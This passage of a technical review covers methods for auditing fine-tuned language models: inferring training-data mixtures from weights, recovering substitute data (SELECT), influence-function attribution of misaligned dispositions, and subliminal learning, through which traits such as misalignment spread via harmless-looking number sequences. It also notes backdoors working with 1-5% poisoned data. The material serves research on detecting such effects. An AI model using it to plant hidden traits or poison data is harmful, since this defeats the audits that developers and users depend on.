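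Rane could still identify every dataset from the weights after training a third adapter for each on a newly drawn sample, which for most datasets overlapped little with the first. The 100% accuracy therefore does not come just from recognizing particular training examples. Each dataset evidently changes the weights in a distinctive way, perhaps because of its format, style or typical length. A classifier that relies on these differences can be very accurate on familiar datasets but not on new ones. In a pilot, Rane got 100% accuracy on domains for this reason, and found the mistake by shuffling the labels.

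None of the 48 weight features records a direction, which probably explains part of their weakness. The features also depend on the training recipe. When Rane tried adapters of other ranks, predictions from the weight features classified all five rank-64 adapters as medical, while the predictions from outputs didn't change with rank.

An older and larger experiment did include directions. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, each on science questions from a random subset of 19 sources, and used several networks to predict which sources each adapter had been trained on. The best network, which used the full product of the adapter's two matrices, was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 55.1% for one that used only singular values. The test was hard because all the sources contained similar questions.

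The training data was easier to infer from their adapters for an image generator. The best network identified which of ten kinds of object had been in the training images with 90.4% accuracy, against 65.6% from singular values alone. But singular values were better for predicting how many kinds there were, at 73.1% against 46.8%. The sizes of the directions seem to reflect how much a model learned from, and the directions themselves seem to reflect what was in the data. Salama, Kahana and colleagues, in *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, likewise used norms and singular values to estimate the number of training examples.

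Two other studies support the idea that the weights reflect the data. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Non-Euclidean Foundation Models and Geometric Learning*, reports that fine-tuned weights capture information about their training sets. It also suggests that the final weights may be predictable from a partly fine-tuned model, which worked in certain cases. Its abstract describes ongoing work and gives no figures, so it adds little to the evidence here. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained a network to predict the mixture of text used to train small language models from their weights, without running any examples through them. Its error was 25% lower than that of earlier networks of this kind, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

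### Estimating the mixture from what the model writes

Outputs did at least as well as weights in Rane's test, so an auditor might use outputs alone. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of domains in a model's original training text, not its fine-tuning data, from text the model writes in response to neutral prompts. It sorts this text into domains with a classifier, then corrects for the classifier's known mistakes.

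Suppose the classifier labels 90% of real code as code, but also 20% of prose. If it labels 41% of the model's text as code, the true share $\pi$ satisfies

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.41$$

which gives $\pi = 0.3$. With more domains, the method solves the same kind of equation for all of them together.

Luo and colleagues scored the estimates by their percentage overlap with the published mixture. On four models with six domains, the overlap was 79% to 95%, while eleven estimators built on membership inference reached at most 48%. The overlap fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 domains, and to 30% with 87 programming languages, where the best membership inference method scored only about three points lower.

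They argue that membership inference is the wrong tool for estimating shares, even if it works well on single examples. Its errors accumulate over many examples, and it detects some kinds of text, such as memorised code, more easily than others, so adding up its answers overestimates their shares. It is therefore a weak baseline for methods that estimate a mixture. It probably did well on BERT because, in that setting, training on many examples of a class improves the model on the whole class, whether or not it saw the test examples.

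### What the auditor has to know already

WARP can only divide the data among domains that the auditor has listed. Its shares always add up to 100%, so if 60% of the fine-tuning data came from a domain missing from the list, WARP would spread that 60% over the listed domains without warning. LLMSurgeon has the same limitation. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) reports that even a method that infers what text a tokenizer was built from needs samples of each candidate domain.

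The trained readout needs practice models as well as a list. The 32 it used had the same base model, number of examples and training procedure as the models in the test. An auditor examining a stranger's model would have to guess the procedure. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether a straight path is a useful approximation when a model has gone through several stages of training with different objectives, as most current chat models have.

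A domain's share of the training data may also differ from its effect on the weights. If the base model already predicts legal text well, even a lot of legal text in the fine-tuning data will hardly reduce the loss, and the softmax readout will tend to underestimate that text's share. The trained readout can correct for this if its practice data has the same properties.

### The same topics can teach opposite values

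A perfect estimate of the topics in the training data would be identical for two models fine-tuned on 40% medical and 60% financial questions, even if one was trained on careful answers and the other on reckless ones. It would also be the same for insecure code with and without an educational reason for it, and for Paul's adapters, where reversing the preferences keeps every prompt and answer in the dataset.

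Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, because the topic of the training data is unrelated to the disposition the model learns. If a model learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an accurate estimate of its training mixture would be 100% numbers, which would not reveal the preference.

WARP doesn't have to use topics, however. An auditor could define one domain as reckless answers and another as careful answers to the same questions. On a straight path, and again leaving out the rescaling, the difference between their average scores would be roughly

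$$\bar m_{\text{reckless}} - \bar m_{\text{careful}} \approx \frac{\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - \mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{base}})}{\lVert\tau\rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the margin that Nadaf used, the average log-probability of the bad answers minus that of the good ones. This is a sensible measure of a shift in values, but the auditor could get the top of the fraction by running both models on the answers, without any gradients or pseudo-checkpoints. The auditor would also have to suspect recklessness in the first place and have examples of it.

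Nobody has tested WARP this way. The Yelp experiment comes closest, since its domains are favourable and unfavourable opinions, and on BERT the error was only 0.022. But WARP was estimating the mix of reviews in the training data, and an accurate estimate of that doesn't show that the model became more positive or negative about anything else.

Even if we knew the share of bad examples, we couldn't be sure how the model would behave. Four models trained entirely on the "evil numbers" dataset did not become broadly misaligned, and Qwen2.5-32B became misaligned from insecure code with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. A small share can also do a lot of damage. Backdoors in the earlier experiments worked when 1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned, and WARP's average error is about that large on BERT and much larger on GPT-2.

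## Finding the training examples behind a weight change

WARP's domain shares are too coarse to identify which examples to remove before retraining a model that has picked up a bad disposition. A developer who still has the training data can estimate how much each example contributed to the weight change, but an outsider with only the two sets of weights can at best look for texts that could have caused it.

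### Searching a pool of text for a match

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, developed a method for the outsider, called SELECT. It follows from how gradient descent works. A training step on example $x$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. The weight difference is the sum of all the steps:

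$$\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = -\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ell(x_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

If the weights move only a little, each gradient stays close to its value at the base model. The weight difference then points roughly along the sum of the examples' negative gradients, so SELECT looks for texts whose negative gradients add up to that direction. (The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign. Taken literally, it would pick texts that push the model the wrong way.)

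1. Take a pool of public text, such as 10,000 Wikipedia passages.
2. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, have it label every passage. A gradient requires a correct answer, and the outsider doesn't have one, so the model's own answer serves as a pseudo-label.
3. Compute each passage's gradient in the model's last layer, at several points on the straight line between the two models. Compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
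4. Add passages to the selection one at a time. Each time, choose the one that best turns the running total towards the weight difference.

This last step is a greedy search: it makes the best choice available each time and never revises an earlier one. Suppose the weight difference points along $(1,1)$ and three passages push the weights by $(3,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Their dot products with $(1,1)$ are 5, 4 and 3, so picking the two highest scores gives $(3,2)$ and $(3,1)$, whose sum, $(6,3)$, leans too far towards the first weight. A greedy search by direction starts with $(3,2)$ and then adds $(1,2)$, for a total of $(4,4)$, which points exactly along $(1,1)$.

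The paper's objective is a sum of dot products, so a greedy search should choose the same passages as a simple ranking. The two gave very different results in the experiments, so the program presumably compares directions or discourages similar choices in some other way.

### Good substitutes for the original data

Morris and colleagues tested SELECT by retraining the base model on 1,000 chosen passages. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, they measured accuracy on three classification tasks: AG News (four classes), DBPedia (14) and IMDB (two). For Llama 3.2 they measured perplexity, where lower is better.

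| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB | Llama 3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% | 3.31 | 4.15 |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 9.93 | 20.97 |
| Lowest perplexity | 63.0% | 53.0% | 54.4% | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% | 2.30 | 2.61 |
| Original data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 2.01 | 2.15 |

SELECT beat every other way of choosing passages, but on the 1-billion-weight Llama model it barely beat taking those with the lowest perplexity, which requires no gradients. Morris and colleagues call the Llama test supervised fine-tuning, but the data were plain passages rather than instructions with answers, so the test doesn't show that SELECT can find instruction data. They also used a validation set to pick the best of 100 rounds of retraining, and an outsider might not have such a set.

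The chosen passages were useful, but they were not the original training data. For AG News they came from Wikipedia, while the model had learned from news stories. Morris and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between the chosen texts and the true ones. On AG News this distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT, and it fell to 0.685 in a separate test when they replaced all the chosen texts with true ones. In the Llama tests, every method had a distance between 1.329 and 1.331, although their perplexities ranged from 2.30 to more than 40. A set of texts can therefore reproduce much of a model's behaviour but give almost no information about which texts its developer used.

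The results also depend on the pool. On AG News, a pool of stories from that dataset gave an accuracy of 81.8%, only slightly better than the 79.2% from Wikipedia, but a pool of film reviews gave only 36.3%. In another test, Morris and colleagues put some of the true training data into the pool, and the selected data came closer to the original as the share of true data rose from about 10% to 90%. They take this as a sign that an outsider could find leaked data. But a random selection would also contain more true examples as their share of the pool rose, so they would need to report how much better SELECT was than random selection at picking them.

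### Why the weights do not determine the data

Suppose that example $a$ pushes the weights by $(1,0)$, $b$ by $(0,1)$ and $c$ by $(1,1)$, and that the total change is $(2,2)$. At least three training sets fit:

$$\{a,b,c\}, \qquad \{c,c\}, \qquad \{a,a,b,b\}$$

If $c$ is a reckless answer and the other two are harmless, an auditor who finds $\{c,c\}$ will attribute the weight change to two reckless answers, although the real data may have contained none. Examples can also cancel out. If one added example changes the weights by $(1,0)$ and another by $(-1,0)$, the total stays the same, so in this simple picture the auditor can't detect either of them from it.

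A real model has billions of weights instead of two, and an exact match in all of them would be much stronger evidence. But SELECT's gradients are approximations, so it can't require an exact match. It also compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers. With 10,000 candidate passages, there are more unknowns than equations, so many different weighted combinations have the same total.

In real training, the weight change also depends on the order of the examples. For instance, suppose a model has one weight $w$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on example $p$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$ on example $q$. Starting from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.5, training on $p$ and then $q$ takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. The opposite order takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the net change has the opposite sign.

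An example's effect can also shrink each time it is repeated. Two passes over $p$ take the weight from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, so the second pass adds half as much as the first. The Adam optimizer complicates this further by rescaling each step using a running record of earlier gradients, which makes an example's effect depend on what came before it. When Morris and colleagues varied the optimizer, SELECT worked better on a model trained with plain gradient descent (perplexity 1.97) than on one trained with Adam (2.15).

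Gradients also change direction during training. For example, Nadaf's first-step gradients on insecure code were poor predictors of where misaligned models end up. SELECT's intermediate points partly address this, but they lie on a straight line, and the true training path may not.

Checking a candidate dataset is much easier than finding one. Someone who knew the exact training procedure, including the order of the examples, could retrain the model on the candidate and compare the weights. An outsider without a candidate would have too many possible datasets to test this way.

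### Influence functions

A developer who has the data faces an easier problem, called training-data attribution. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but testing every example in a dataset of 6,000 would take 6,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate these changes without retraining.

Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure the behaviour of interest, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Assume that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Giving example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ shifts this minimum by $\delta$, which satisfies

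$$H\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell(z) = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour gives the influence of $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the behaviour is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. For example, suppose a model's single weight learns the average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4. The influence of the 9 on the weight is $9-4=5$, so the predicted change from removing it is $-5/3\approx-1.7$. The true change is $-2.5$, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

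A language model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, far too large a matrix to store or invert. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also point out that developers rarely train networks to a minimum of the loss, and that the true effect of removing one example depends heavily on chance differences between training runs.

The simplest approximation ignores the Hessian and scores an example only by how well its push on the weights, $-\nabla\ell(z)$, lines up with $\nabla\phi$. SELECT starts from a score of the same form, with the whole weight difference in place of $\nabla\phi$. Since much of that difference may concern format or subject, an auditor interested in values could use Fierro and Roger's contrastive vector instead. Examples that teach only the format should then score close to zero. None of the experiments here tested this.

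### How well attribution predicts removals

The usual test is the linear datamodelling score, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset they add up the scores of its examples, and then they correlate these sums with what the retrained models actually do. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test with 400 retrainings of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text:

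| Method | How it works | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | splits the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | approximates the Hessian layer by layer at the final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | compresses the gradients and estimates the Hessian from them | 0.18 |

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also found scores above 0.99 for MAGIC, on a 92-million-weight model trained on 2,048 examples. The paper's new method, which needs less computation, reached 39% of MAGIC's score when the researchers removed 1% of the data. Accurate attribution is therefore possible, at least for small models, but it requires rerunning the training and saving its intermediate states. Methods that use only a single finished model are much less accurate.

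Influence functions can also be slow. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with them, not counting the time for the Hessian. At that rate, a million examples would take about 13 days.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked examples are relevant to the behaviour. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern, and used test sentences that only the model trained with them got right. They measured what share of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. The highest share was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars." For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself," it was at most 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the pattern without containing it, such as one about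 a boy who hurt his knee.

The results for facts were worse. At most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two halves, along with many that mentioned only one, the Wikipedia-trained model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can apparently learn or guess many facts from indirect evidence, which makes it hard to attribute its answers to particular sentences.

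### Tracing a disposition instead of one answer

A disposition doesn't correspond to any single output, so the first step is to choose a suitable $\phi$. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and collected ten answers to each of 44 questions. They had a judge model score each answer for alignment, then weighted the answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. This cancels much of what the answers to a question have in common, such as being in English, and leaves the difference between better and worse ones.

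They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each choice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Attribution identified examples that mattered more than others, and its ranking was informative at both ends. Training on only the most influential tenth raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much.

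But removing the worst examples barely helped, because the data was redundant. A random 5% of it was enough to make the model as misaligned as the full dataset did, so removing any fifth still leaves 16 times as many examples as it takes to do this. When thousands of examples teach the same disposition, no small group of them is responsible for it, so a developer would do better to drop the whole dataset.

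An example's influence depended on more than how harmful it looked. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated bad advice from good in a mixed dataset almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC). Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the ranking, and Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the rest.

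An example's influence also depends on the model, so it makes little sense to call an example dangerous without saying for which model. On the dataset of bad advice about cars, influence rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85.

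Kowal and colleagues start from a trait instead of a set of answers, replacing $\nabla\phi$ with the gradient of the model's activation along a persona vector, such as the one for "evil". They argue that ordinary influence functions favour training examples that share words with the test question. In one case, the model answered a question about revenge and also mentioned privacy and identity checks. Ordinary influence functions selected data about legal terms and tax relief, while the trait version selected data about crime and oppression. In retraining tests on four datasets, each half benign and half bad, the trait version was the best at finding examples whose removal made the model less evil.

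On real data, the best results came from a much simpler method, ranking training examples by the dot product of their activations with the persona vector. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and the model's evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Ranking the conversations took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. Training on the 5% ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same score for following instructions as training on the full dataset. The original increase was very small, so this is only weak evidence that the method would correct a serious shift.

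### A trait with no visible cause in the data

All of these searches assume that the responsible examples have some recognisable connection to the behaviour. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, shows that they need not. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
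2. Ask it to continue thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says it is the cat. More worrying traits, including misalignment, can spread in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other language models inspect the data and put hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect, which suggests that the numbers are not a code with a readable meaning.

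For the effect to occur, teacher and student usually have to share a base model. The mathematics in Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, helps to explain why. They represent the trait as a small vector $\Delta$ added to the teacher's activations, and let the student learn a vector of its own from the teacher's numbers. On average, the student's first step points along $F\Delta$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ describes how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions of numbers. Write $\lambda_i$ for the strength of direction $i$, which is never negative, and $\Delta_i$ for the trait's component along it. The overlap between the first step and the trait is then

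$$\Delta^{\top}F\Delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\Delta_i^2 \ge 0$$

So for a small enough $\Delta$, the student's first training step can't, on average, move it away from the trait, whatever the text is about. This holds only if a direction has the same effect in both models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a trait vector to a model generally helped it predict numbers that the same model had written under the influence of that trait. But when a different model had written the numbers, the corresponding vector made OLMo's predictions worse.

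The formula also shows how the initial gradient can be a poor guide to where training will end. Suppose the trait is $(1,1)$ and the two directions have strengths 10 and 0.1. The first step points along $(10, 0.1)$, almost entirely in the first direction, and its cosine with the trait is 0.71. With a step size of 0.1, the student learns the first component in one step but needs 100 steps to learn 63% of the second and 500 to learn 99%. Chen, Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. The initial gradient matched the trait poorly, but long training on 500 sequences recovered the trait almost exactly, provided the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token.

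Tens of thousands of sequences gave a worse result when they included only the numbers the teacher happened to write. Each number is a random draw with very little information about the trait, and it takes many draws to average out the noise. An attribution score for a single sequence would probably be mostly noise too.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the LoRA rank. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. Blank and colleagues found that it required an optimizer like Adam. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which adds a vector to the teacher's activations instead of using a prompt, reports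 that the trait also spreads under full fine-tuning. It also cites other work in which the trait spread under plain gradient descent.

### Searching for data that looks harmless

The examples that cause a subliminal trait contain nothing suspicious, so a person, keyword list or language model that checks one example at a time can't be expected to find them. Data that passes this kind of inspection may still be unsafe.

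SELECT could be misleading here. If it searched a pool of web pages for texts that push a model towards loving cats, it might choose pages about cats. Those pages could reproduce the preference. But an auditor who mistook them for the original data would look for cat stories in a dataset that contained only numbers.

The weights may be more informative than the training data. Nief and colleagues found that at LoRA ranks below 64, the top singular vector of each matrix's weight change was enough to produce most of the effect. This may help explain why LoRAcles could detect subliminal learning.

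The base model's gradients on the data sometimes help. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients over number sequences from each teacher. When they had created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its activations, the average gradient in Gemma 2B pointed partly towards that vector. The result was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and when they had created the preference with a prompt, they found no sign of it in either model. They also knew which vectors to compare with, and think they probably wouldn't have recognised the trait otherwise.

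Searching the dataset as a whole works much better. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt $s$ that makes the base model best at predicting the answers $y$ to the questions $x$ in the data:

$$\min_s\; \text{average of } -\ln p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, s)$$

If a teacher model was prompted to write the training data, the prompt that best predicts the data should be the teacher's own. SALVE searches for this prompt by first finding a string of 128 artificial token vectors that predicts the data well, then asking the model to put the string into words. It builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best. On number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the animal in the teacher's prompt. An earlier method that also asks the model to verbalise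 such vectors succeeded in 17 of 20, while seven methods that search for the text directly never succeeded. SALVE also found the trait in some datasets that had not passed it on to a student model.

SALVE also worked on a case closer to learned values. Hu, Koyejo and Potts took a large public set of preference pairs and kept those that agreed best with a prompt describing a trait. Training on these pairs made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select the pairs, and SALVE recovered a description of the trait. The trait came from the choice of which pairs to keep, so the dataset may contain no bad example to remove. To find the cause of such a shift, a developer would have to ask how the dataset was assembled.
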